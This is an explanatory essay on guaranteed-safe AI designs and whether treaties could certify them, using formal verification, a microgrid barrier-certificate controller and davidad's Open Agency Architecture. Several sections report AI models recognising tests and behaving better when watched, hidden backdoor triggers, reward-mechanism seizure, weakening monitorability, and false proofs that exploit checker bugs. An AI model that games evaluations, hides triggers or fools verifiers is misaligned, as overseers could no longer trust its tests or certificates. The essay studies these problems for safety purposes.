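# Guaranteed-safe AI designs and whether treaties could certify them

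## What would a state need to see before it trusted another state's AI?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposed designs in which an AI system has a mathematically derived, quantitative guarantee about the harm it can do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues introduced the term in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their account, the guarantee comes from a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a procedure that checks the system against both. They argue that once AI systems become dangerous enough, developers should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

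Anyone can check a proof, including someone who distrusts its author, so rival governments might accept proofs about each other's AI where they would not accept assurances. This could make treaty certification possible, in which the parties to a treaty accept that a particular AI system meets an agreed safety standard.

### Frontier systems and learned behaviour

Such a treaty would most need to cover frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late 2026. Each is a large neural network, in effect an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that start out random. During training, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error slightly. This process repeats over trillions of fragments.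 Further training then rewards the answers and actions that people or automated graders score highly.

Nobody writes down the behaviour that training gives an AI system. A reviewer can find the line of code that blocks an overdraft in a bank's software, but a frontier system has no such line for declining to help with a weapon. Any disposition to decline is spread across the system's weights, and researchers can read only fragments of it. Training can also produce behaviour that developers did not intend. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded through human feedback, which could earn its reward by doing what people want or by seizing control of the mechanism that delivers the reward. Developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI),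 a British government research body that tests frontier models before release.

### Verification in arms control

Verification in an arms-control treaty lets one party check another's compliance without relying on its word. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that ran from 2011 to February 2026, each side declared how many missiles and bombers it had and where it kept them. Each could then send inspectors to the other's bases at short notice, up to 18 times a year, to check those declarations. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which the host could keep covered to hide their design.

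Much of how states verify nuclear arms treaties carries over to AI. The evidence has to persuade someone who assumes the other side might cheat, without exposing secrets that the other side has a right to keep. Counting is harder to carry over, because a warhead is either on the missile or it isn't, while an AI system's safety depends on what it would do in situations that mostly have not happened yet.

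### Tests, arguments and proofs

Evidence about those situations comes in three kinds. The first is test results, which record what a system did in cases an evaluator chose. The second is a developer's argument, based on test results and other facts, that the risk is acceptably low. Engineers call this argument a safety case when it is set out in full. The third is a proof, which shows by logic that the system has a certain property if stated assumptions are true, and which holds for every input those assumptions allow. Producing such proofs about programs and devices is called formal verification.

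A sorting function, a small program that puts a list of numbers in order, shows how a proof differs from a test. A tester feeds it the list 3, 1, 2, gets back 1, 2, 3, and then tries other lists. There are 2^320 possible lists of ten 32-bit whole numbers, roughly a 2 followed by 96 zeros, so the tester can check only a sample. Suppose the programmer has planted a flaw that makes the function scramble any list containing one particular number, which only the programmer knows. If the tester tries a million random ten-item lists, the chance that the number appears in any of them is about one in 430, so the function will almost certainly pass every test.

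To prove the function correct, one first has to say what "correct" means. For sorting, the specification has two conditions, and both must hold for every input list:

- In the output, no item is smaller than the one before it.
- The output contains exactly the items of the input, each the same number of times.

Without the second condition, a function that always returned an empty list would pass. One sorting function returns an empty list unchanged. Given a longer list, it sets aside the first item, x, sorts the rest by the same method, and then inserts x just before the first item that is at least as large as x, or at the end if there is none.

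The proof is by induction on the length of the list. Both conditions hold trivially for the empty list. Suppose they hold for every list of n items, and consider a list of n + 1. The function sets one item, x, aside and, by supposition, sorts the remaining n correctly. It then inserts x so that everything to its left is smaller and everything to its right is at least as large, which keeps the list in order. The result contains the n sorted items and x, so no items have been lost. The function is therefore correct for lists of every length.

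That short proof covers every list, including any with a number the author might have wanted to hide. A reader who distrusts the author can still follow each step. A proof checker can too. This is a small program that takes a proof written in a formal language (a proof certificate) and accepts or rejects it, without having to find the proof itself.

The guarantee covers only what the specification states, and it holds only if the assumptions are true. The sorting proof doesn't cover how long the function takes, and it assumes that the computer has enough memory and compares numbers correctly. For a frontier system, the gap between what can be proved and what people care about is far wider. Nobody has a two-line definition of "does no serious harm", and harm happens in the world, beyond the program's output. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a model of the world, one can verify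 only how outputs relate to inputs, while people care about how inputs lead to outcomes.

### Why test results would not satisfy a rival

Evaluators of frontier systems face the same problem as the tester of the sorting function, but with vastly more possible inputs and no agreed list of right answers. They give the system prepared tasks and run red-teaming exercises, in which people try to provoke it into misbehaving. Both methods find faults that developers can fix. But a red team can miss a serious failure, and Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that such testing yields no rigorous, quantifiable guarantee. They note that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

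A test record without failures puts only a weak upper bound on a system's failure rate. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate in such trials is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion trials would therefore take about three billion trials without a failure. Even that bound holds only while real use resembles the tests. In an example from the same paper, a self-driving car's record of a million safe miles stops being informative if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars.

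Tests resemble real use least when they measure whether a model *will* misbehave, which is what matters most for a treaty. These tests are less developed than tests of whether a model *can* do something dangerous. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes them as still nascent, and in later work AISI acknowledged that it tries only a limited number of scenarios.

Another concern is evaluation awareness, the ability of an AI system to recognise that it is being tested. In one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. This matters only if it changes the system's behaviour, and the evidence on that is newer and patchier. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audit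 of the same model. Investigators examined the network's internal states and judged that in 43% of transcripts it had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic disclosed neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of the same model, a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment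 was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Other results point in the opposite direction. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated scenarios in which a model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company. The four models they studied, now a generation or more old, could not reliably tell these scenarios from real use. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. This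 may also help to explain peralice's finding, since the added line partly revealed the test's purpose.

So a test can make a model look better or worse than it is, and evaluators cannot yet predict which. A developer can tolerate this because it sees its own model in daily use and can correct its estimates, but an inspecting state would see mostly test results. The problem is not limited to American models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

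An inspecting state would also have to allow for deliberate deception. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the full exhaust controls only then. A government could similarly train an AI system to recognise an inspection and behave safely only then. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour. A developer can conceal a backdoor so well that finding it without knowing the trigger is as hard as breaking a cipher. The trigger works like the secret number in the sorting function, but nobody can read an AI system line by line to look for it.

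Monitoring a system while it works is the natural fallback, so AISI treats it as increasingly important, but it is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Why a developer's argument would not satisfy one either

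A safety case can include evidence that no single test covers, such as how well a company guards its systems or what it learned from earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a full-scale example. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI behaviour at odds with what its developers intend, supports an overall judgement with eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. That claim rests on four sub-claims, which draw on evidence such as Anthropic's experience with its previous models and the results of its own alignment assessment. The steps in the argument are expressed as rough likelihoods, such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Anthropic also lists as a limitation the chance that evaluation awareness is more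 prevalent than it believes, so the argument shares the weakness of the tests it relies on.

Outside reviewers can probe such an argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done so several times for Anthropic. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes an earlier safety case that METR and a separate team within Anthropic each critiqued. Both disputed details but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. In the latest and more critical review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also judged, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not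 confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

A hostile reviewer is unlikely to have less doubt than a friendly one, and would also see less of the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic held a veto over publication, which it did not use. Since then, the company has given a METR team access close to that of an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it chose this over publishing everything because some of the evidence could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The first results appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, saying it wanted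 to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers.

A rival state with its own AI industry would have to be convinced by the argument, but it is also one of the developers from whom the evidence must be kept. A treaty could in principle give foreign inspectors the role METR now has, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing agreeing to that for its most advanced systems.

A proof is attractive because it holds even if its author acts in bad faith or the system behaves differently when observed. Whether proofs can offer this advantage for real AI systems depends on two questions. The first is whether guaranteed-safe designs can supply a certificate that a rival would accept, for systems powerful enough to be worth a treaty. The second is whether, even with such a certificate, anyone would use the certified systems while uncertified ones were cheaper, quicker to build or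 more capable.

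## How do a world model, a specification and a verifier produce a guarantee?

Unlike the sorting proof, a guarantee about an AI system has to cover what its outputs do in the world. Suppose a company wants a delivery robot to cross a warehouse aisle that forklifts also use. To guarantee that the robot will rarely hit one, the company needs a world model, which describes how the robot and the forklifts move and how likely a collision is after each action the robot might take. It needs a safety specification, which sets the acceptable risk, such as at most a 1% chance of any collision in ten crossings. It also needs a verifier, a procedure that checks whether the robot's control program stays within that limit in the world the model describes.

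In the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give, the guarantee that these components produce has to meet three conditions:

- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof certificate, a limit on a probability, a guarantee that holds only in the long run, or something comparable.
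- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification. Where feasible it errs on the side of caution, by allowing more outcomes than can really occur.

The "system" here includes the hardware and software around the AI. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can show that the network, or each of its outputs, satisfies the specification. Engineers use the term "gatekeeper" for a component that holds back each output until the verifier approves it.

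### The definition in symbols

An appendix to the same paper states the definition mathematically, using four objects:

- A policy, π, is the AI's rule for acting. It takes everything the AI has observed and done so far, and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model, m, takes the current state of the world and an action. It gives a set of probability distributions over what comes next, meaning the next state and what the AI observes.
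- A specification, ψ, gives each combination of a policy and a world model a score, ψ(π, m), between 0 and 1. The score could be the probability that nothing forbidden happens.
- A verifier, V, takes the policy and the world model and returns a set of numbers, usually a range, that should contain the score.

The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies within a permissible set, such as all numbers from 0.99 upwards.

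Suppose the company knows only that the chance of a collision per warehouse crossing is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, depending on the traffic. The world model then contains one distribution for every value in that interval. Over ten crossings, the chance of no collision is at best 0.9999^10, or about 0.9990, and at worst 0.999^10, or just over 0.9900. The verifier returns this range, and the robot passes because all of it is above 0.99. Over eleven crossings, the bottom of the range drops to 0.9891, and the robot fails.

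### Uncertain models and unpredictable people

The company in this example faces Knightian uncertainty, because it has no basis for assigning probabilities to the values in the interval. If it treated the two ends as equally likely and averaged the results, it would approve up to 18 crossings. But if the higher collision rate were correct, the chance of a collision in 18 crossings would be about 1.8%, nearly twice the limit. Keeping the whole set of models avoids this mistake, because the guarantee must hold for every model in the set. However, a wide set can rule out safe behaviour, so the framework also allows a probability distribution over models, which suits cases where evidence shows that some are more likely than others.

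Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of it that is both accurate and easy to interpret, and point out that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest instead a nondeterministic world model, which lists the things a person might do without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to establish that the system is safe whichever of these things the person does.

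For a forklift driver, the list might include every speed and turn the truck is physically capable of, so nobody has to predict what the driver will do. But that list would include driving straight at the robot, and no plan that enters the aisle could be proved safe against that. The engineers would have to exclude some behaviour to get a useful result, and the guarantee would not apply to a driver who behaved that way.

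### How strong is the guarantee?

Each component can be more or less rigorous. The paper ranks the options for each by how much safety they would provide if they worked, not by how practical they are. The three scales are separate, so level 5 on one is not equivalent to level 5 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
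| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
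| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks define some of the terms | Automated search for failures, from inputs and outputs alone |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts, all audited by people | The same search, also using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
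| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which a proof can bring to zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. Red-teaming and standard test suites are well below that level. Levels 6 and 7 are also insufficient, because the search would eventually find every failure but nobody can say how many remain at a given time. The paper's definition still accepts such long-run guarantees, so a system could count as guaranteed safe without a strong guarantee. A treaty would need the stricter standard, because a government has to decide by a certain date whether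 to accept a system.

One system can combine several levels. For example, a car maker might model a sensor very rigorously and pedestrians more roughly. Specifications are also easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody has formally defined what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but "the car does not hit anyone" can be expressed in terms of positions and speeds.

A specification also differs from the rewards that developers use in training because it has a maximum score, and a system that reaches it has nothing more to gain. An AI that maximises an unlimited reward always has a reason to push further. Specifying harm in general is a harder problem than any in the warehouse example, and it is unclear how far anyone can do it.

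### Why a short program can check a long proof

Finding a proof about a complicated system can take an enormous search, but checking one takes very little. A small example from logic shows why. Write "→" for "implies", and start from two axioms, which hold whatever statements replace A, B and C:

- Axiom 1: A → (B → A)
- Axiom 2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

There is one rule: from X and X → Y, conclude Y. The task is to prove that any statement p implies itself.

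1. p → ((p → p) → p), by Axiom 1 with p for A and p → p for B.
2. (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)), by Axiom 2 with p for A, p → p for B and p for C.
3. (p → (p → p)) → (p → p), by the rule from lines 1 and 2.
4. p → (p → p), by Axiom 1 with p for both A and B.
5. p → p, by the rule from lines 4 and 3.

Finding this proof takes some ingenuity, because it isn't obvious from the goal that p → p should replace B on the first line, and there are infinitely many other substitutions to try. Checking the proof is mechanical because each line cites the axiom or earlier lines it relies on. The proof checker makes the stated substitution and compares the result with what is written, symbol by symbol, repeating the process for every line even if there are a million.

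In Metamath, a computer language for formal proofs, every step applies an axiom or a statement already proved, and the checkers do not fill in missing steps. Raph Levien wrote one of these checkers in about 300 lines of Python. Five checkers, written by different people in five programming languages, routinely check the main Metamath library, so a bug would have to occur in all of them for a false proof to pass. One checker, *metamath knife*, checks more than 28,000 proofs in under a second.

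A state that received a rival's proof would therefore have to trust only the proof checker, a few hundred lines of code that its own programmers could read or write themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the checker.

Popular proof software is bigger than this, and in 2026 it turned out to be easier to fool than many users had assumed. Lean (2026), a programming language and proof system whose users include Google and Microsoft, has a small trusted core called the kernel. Several people have written independent versions of the kernel, and disagreements between them expose bugs. On 28 July, the Lean developers fixed a bug in the official kernel that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, showed that one false proof could exploit both this bug and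 an unrelated one in nanoda, an independent checker. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers.

Six days before that fix, the Lean developers had repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from an OpenAI model. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because of a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text.

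All of these were programming errors, and the underlying logic was sound. But anyone who relies on a proof also relies on all the software involved in accepting it, and a cheat can look for a separate bug in each of several checkers. Treaty certificates would come from a party with a motive to do so, so a checker as minimal as Metamath's is worth some inconvenience.

### How errors in the world model add up

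Even a flawless proof guarantees that a system is safe only if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues account for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose that at each step, the probability that the world model is wrong is at most e, given that it has been right so far. The probability that it is right at all of the first n steps is then at least (1 − e)^n. A policy proved safe for n steps is safe as long as the model is right, so the system stays safe for n steps with at least that probability.

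Over a million steps, this gives a minimum of about 0.37 if e is one in a million, and about 0.999 if e is one in a billion. A result of 0.37 means that the proof cannot rule out a 63% chance of an accident. The actual chance may be lower, because many errors in a model are harmless.

The power-grid controller in the next example acts every 3.2 milliseconds, so it takes a million steps in only 53 minutes. The table shows the minimum probability of safety for longer periods of operation.

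| Running time | Steps | e = one in a million | e = one in a billion | e = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 minutes | 1 million | 0.37 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 1 day | 27 million | almost 0 | 0.973 | 0.99997 |
| 1 year | 9.9 billion | almost 0 | 0.00005 | 0.990 |

An error rate that seems excellent over an hour provides practically no guarantee over a year. One remedy is to use a world model that allows a range of outcomes. Such a model is wrong only when reality falls outside that range, so widening the range lowers the error rate e but makes proofs harder to find.

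Another remedy is to certify a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. This makes each proof easier, but it does not by itself reduce the total risk. If each daily certificate guarantees a probability of safety of at least 0.973, multiplying them over a year still gives a minimum of only 0.00005. The benefit comes from letting engineers compare the model with new observations and correct it between certificates.

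Errors can also do damage before the next renewal, so Dalrymple and colleagues want software to monitor the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and to disable the AI if it finds any. Switching the AI off would often be dangerous, for example when it is driving a car in traffic. In those cases, a trustworthy backup system has to take over and bring things to a safe state.

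### A power-grid controller from start to finish

According to *ARIA SAGEflex*, a British project on coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, the industry has not adopted a promising form of machine learning for this job because the method lacks safety guarantees. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) shows how such a guarantee could work on a smaller system. It presents a controller for a microgrid, a local network that can run with or without the main grid. This one has solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery.

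The controller regulates the voltage from the solar panels. The specification requires that voltage to always stay within 3% of the 480-volt target, which means between 465.6 and 494.4 volts.

The world model is a set of differential equations that describe how the equipment's voltage, frequency and phase change over time, depending on the control signal.

The main controller is a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 units, and nobody proved anything about the network itself. It learned to control the voltage over a million simulated steps. The training rewarded it for staying close to the target and heavily penalised any action that would have required the backup to take over.

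The backup controller is a conventional design called a droop controller, which adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power. It is slower and less accurate than the network, but simple enough for a proof.

The proof takes the form of a barrier certificate. This is a function, h, that gives a number for every state of the grid and is negative for every unsafe state. Damare and colleagues looked for a function that also satisfies the following condition while the backup controller is in charge:

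rate of change of h + σ(h) ≥ 0

Here σ is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. If h starts positive, it can therefore never become negative, so the grid can never reach an unsafe state. For the three versions of the microgrid in the study, h was a polynomial with 41, 67 or 92 terms.

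An algorithm searched for h. The researchers also implemented an alternative, in which a neural network learns a candidate for h and an optimiser either confirms that it works or returns a counterexample for further training. This division of labour is central to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British government research programme, in which AI does the hard work of finding certificates and a small trusted program checks them.

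Every 3.2 milliseconds, the neural network proposes an action and the runtime monitor estimates what h would be at the end of the step if that action were applied. The estimate uses a Taylor expansion, a standard approximation based on the current value of h and its rates of change. The monitor then subtracts the largest error the approximation could have. If the result is zero or less, the backup controller takes over. The backup also takes over if the grid is so close to the edge of its operating range that the error limit might not hold.

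The safety of the whole system follows by induction, as it did for the sorting function. Suppose h is positive at the start of a step. If the monitor lets the network act, h will still be positive at the end of the step. Otherwise, the backup controller keeps h positive. So if the grid starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, it stays safe at every later step. The monitor returns control to the network when h has recovered enough, according to a rule of thumb that does not affect safety.

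Damare and colleagues tested the system on an industry-standard simulator. The neural network clearly outperformed the backup. In the simplest version of the microgrid, it brought the voltage to the target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the backup, and then kept it about four times closer to the target. In 100 ordinary runs of each version, the monitor never intervened.

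From 100,000 starting states, an attack algorithm found 19 inputs that made the network choose a dangerous action (8, 6 and 5 in the three versions of the microgrid). All 19 led to a voltage violation when the network worked alone, and none did when the monitor and backup were present. The guarantee covered these rare failures without anyone having to find them.

The guarantee also reduced performance only slightly. To measure how early the monitor intervenes, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The backup took over at an average of 492.1 volts, about three steps before a violation would have occurred.

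In the framework's terms, the policy is the network, monitor and backup together. The verifier proves that the probability of a violation is zero within the world model, which puts the verifier at level 9. The specification is at level 3 because it is a hand-written rule for one narrow property. The world model is also at roughly level 3, because engineers wrote it and can inspect it, but nobody has proved that it is a sound simplification of physics.

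A sceptical inspector would examine that world model most closely. Its equations leave out the noise in transmission lines, which the simulator includes. With the backup controller in charge, the equations and the simulator differed by at most 0.21% of the voltage, and by at most 0.08% in the version used to test the monitor's timing. In that test, the monitor stepped in at an average of 0.46% below the limit, a wider margin than the difference. But these figures come from simulations, and the proof does not account for the difference or cover a battery that switches between charging and discharging.

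The inspector might also question how the researchers calculated the largest possible error in the approximation. They used a general-purpose optimiser, which can mistake a local peak for the highest one. A certificate meant for a rival would need a proof that the error can't exceed the calculated maximum.

The backup controller's proof relies on the same equations as the monitor, so if the equations are wrong, the backup may not be safe either. Dalrymple and colleagues address this in their example of a self-driving car, where the backup has a less ambitious specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. The main system might have to obey every traffic rule in the conditions it was designed for, while the backup only has to avoid a crash, but in a much wider range of conditions.

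Sometimes nobody can prove in advance that the backup is safe, for instance because it is a neural network too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

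### Learning world models that a verifier can use

Engineers can write equations for a microgrid, but not for a warehouse full of people, let alone an economy. In such settings, a machine has to learn at least part of the world model. Learned models tend to make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations, and they are often too large and opaque for a verifier to analyse.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes learning and verifying at the same time. The AI learns a simplified model of its surroundings that is small enough for formal analysis, and estimates how far the model's behaviour could differ from reality. The verifier accounts for this possible difference when it analyses the model. As the AI gathers data, it updates the model and the estimate, and the guarantee becomes stronger or weaker accordingly.

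Delgrange also uses a warehouse robot as an example. The robot, trained mostly in the main corridor, finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe. Forklifts use the shortcut, but the robot has hardly any data about it. A verifier that used only the model's predictions would approve the route, while one that also tracked how much evidence supports each prediction would mark it as uncertified.

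An existing technique called safe policy improvement applies the same caution to changes in behaviour. It reasons over a set of world models, as described above, and the set contains every model consistent with the data so far. It accepts a new policy only if the policy is at least as good as the old one under all of these models. Delgrange notes that the technique needs a great deal of data and has worked mainly in small problems where the data was collected beforehand.

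If the surroundings change suddenly, for example because someone blocks a corridor, a language model could write a new world model as a short program that existing verification software can read. The verifier would check the program against the specification and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program until it passed. People could also read and inspect the program. Even after it passed, only observation could establish that it matched the actual warehouse.

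Delgrange's paper sets out an agenda and does not report a working system that does all of this. It acknowledges that current methods for estimating a model's error are conservative and usually assume either that the AI has explored everywhere or that its data will not change. Neither assumption holds for an AI that keeps learning and going to new places.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe to use. A model can forget an obstacle that has passed out of view and still predict most scenes very well. Its errors can also grow as it predicts further ahead. This suggests that validating the world model will be a serious difficulty in producing a guarantee.

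A planner can make matters worse because it compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. This favours actions whose outcomes the model wrongly predicts to be good. In the warehouse, the planner will often choose a route that looks clear only because the model leaves out the forklifts.

The limit e in (1 − e)^n therefore has to hold in the situations to which the planner steers the robot, including any that it chooses because the model is wrong about them. Suppose engineers compare a learned model with recordings of ordinary warehouse traffic and find that it is wrong once in a billion steps. They cannot use that figure as e, because the robot's planner will not choose routes at random from those recordings.

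## What designs have been proposed, and how do they differ?

Proposed designs for guaranteed-safe AI differ in what they would prove and in how they would stop a planner from exploiting mistakes in its world model. David Dalrymple would have people review the world model line by line, and then prove that a plan is safe in it. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would prove that programs and machines obey written rules, and would let powerful hardware run only programs with such proofs. Yoshua Bengio would train an AI that only makes predictions, and use its estimates of harm to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

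### The Open Agency Architecture

Before *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared, its lead author, Dalrymple, had published his own design under the name davidad. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed separating three jobs that a frontier system does with a single neural network: learning about the world, planning, and acting. People could then inspect the system's model of the world separately from its goals. Dalrymple wanted the system to be powerful enough to end what he called the acute risk period, the years in which somebody could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe.

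The draft and a longer explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, describe these steps:

1. AI "modellers" turn scientific knowledge into a formal world model, and people review it as programmers review each other's code. Software records who has approved each part and where reviewers disagree. Because scientists hold competing theories, the result is a set of models.
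2. AI "elicitors" help stakeholders state, in the language of the world model, what must not happen. Some elicitors search for futures that satisfy every stated requirement but that people would still hate, which exposes gaps in the list.
3. A policy learns by trial and error inside the world model. A verified simulator keeps confronting it with the worst outcomes that the set of models allows.
4. A verifier tries to prove that the policy respects the requirements in every model in the set.
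5. A bargaining solver chooses among the available policies, which serve some stakeholders better than others.
6. The stakeholders compare the predicted results with what would happen without the AI, and vote on whether to go ahead.
7. The chosen policy goes into operation for a limited time. It makes high-level decisions and delegates narrow tasks to other AI systems, which run for even shorter periods.

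The world model would combine theories at many scales. For a robot moving around a room, the verifier could normally ignore molecules. If the robot were doing a chemistry experiment, the verifier would also need the chemistry to rule out an explosion.

The bargaining solver is the part of the plan that most resembles a treaty negotiation. Suppose two countries share a river and want one AI to run its dams. Three policies have passed verification, and the table shows how much each country would gain under each policy compared with having no AI.

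| Policy | Gain for the upstream country | Gain for the downstream country |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

Neither policy A nor policy B is better than policy C for both countries. But if they toss a fair coin between A and B, each country's expected gain is 5, so both should prefer the toss to C. The solver looks for a Pareto-optimal choice, one where no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off.

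Weighted coins are Pareto-optimal too. A 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B gives the upstream country 5.8 and the downstream country 4.2. To choose between the coins, the solver needs a further rule. A well-known rule from the mathematician John Nash picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains. This favours the fair coin, by 25 to 24.4. davidad does not name a rule, but he wants the random choice to come from a public source that anyone can verify, so that neither country has to trust the other's coin.

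The solver does not settle the hardest political questions. Kolly and Segerie ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, companies, religions or future generations, how much weight each would have, and how anyone would measure their gains. A country would also have a reason to misreport how much it values each policy.

### Four hypotheses

In his draft, davidad listed four hypotheses, and argued that the plan would work if all of them were true:

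- Scientific sufficiency: it is feasible to build a world model that covers enough of the world, accurately enough, to end the acute risk period. People must also understand this model as well as they understand existing science.
- Deontic sufficiency: there are features of possible futures that people can understand and measure, such that humanity is very probably safe from an existential catastrophe if all of them stay near zero. Keeping them near zero must also be feasible.
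- Model-checking feasibility: developers can train policies whose performance and safety a verifier can prove, relative to the world model. Other AI systems may speed up the verifier but must not be able to affect its correctness. All this has to happen soon enough for the necessary coalition to benefit from switching to the new approach.
- Time-bounded optimisation: developers can train capable AI systems to pursue goals only until a deadline, so that they avoid locking the world into a permanent state.

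Building a scientifically sufficient model would take one of the largest science projects in history, although Dalrymple thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie were less confident. They could not say how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to include, and knew of no earlier simulation that used sets of probability distributions as the plan requires.

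Deontic sufficiency rests on the idea that some harms are much easier to define than everything people value. In Dalrymple's example, one can protect people's hearing from loud music by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without knowing anything about music. His requirements would mostly be limits of this kind.

For time-bounded optimisation, developers could make an AI's reward turn negative if it keeps working past a deadline. Kolly and Segerie give example deadlines of a minute for the narrow systems and a week for the top-level policy. The draft itself suggests that the founding coalition might allow the top-level policy decades. That would make the proof much harder, because the chance that the world model fails at some point grows with every step.

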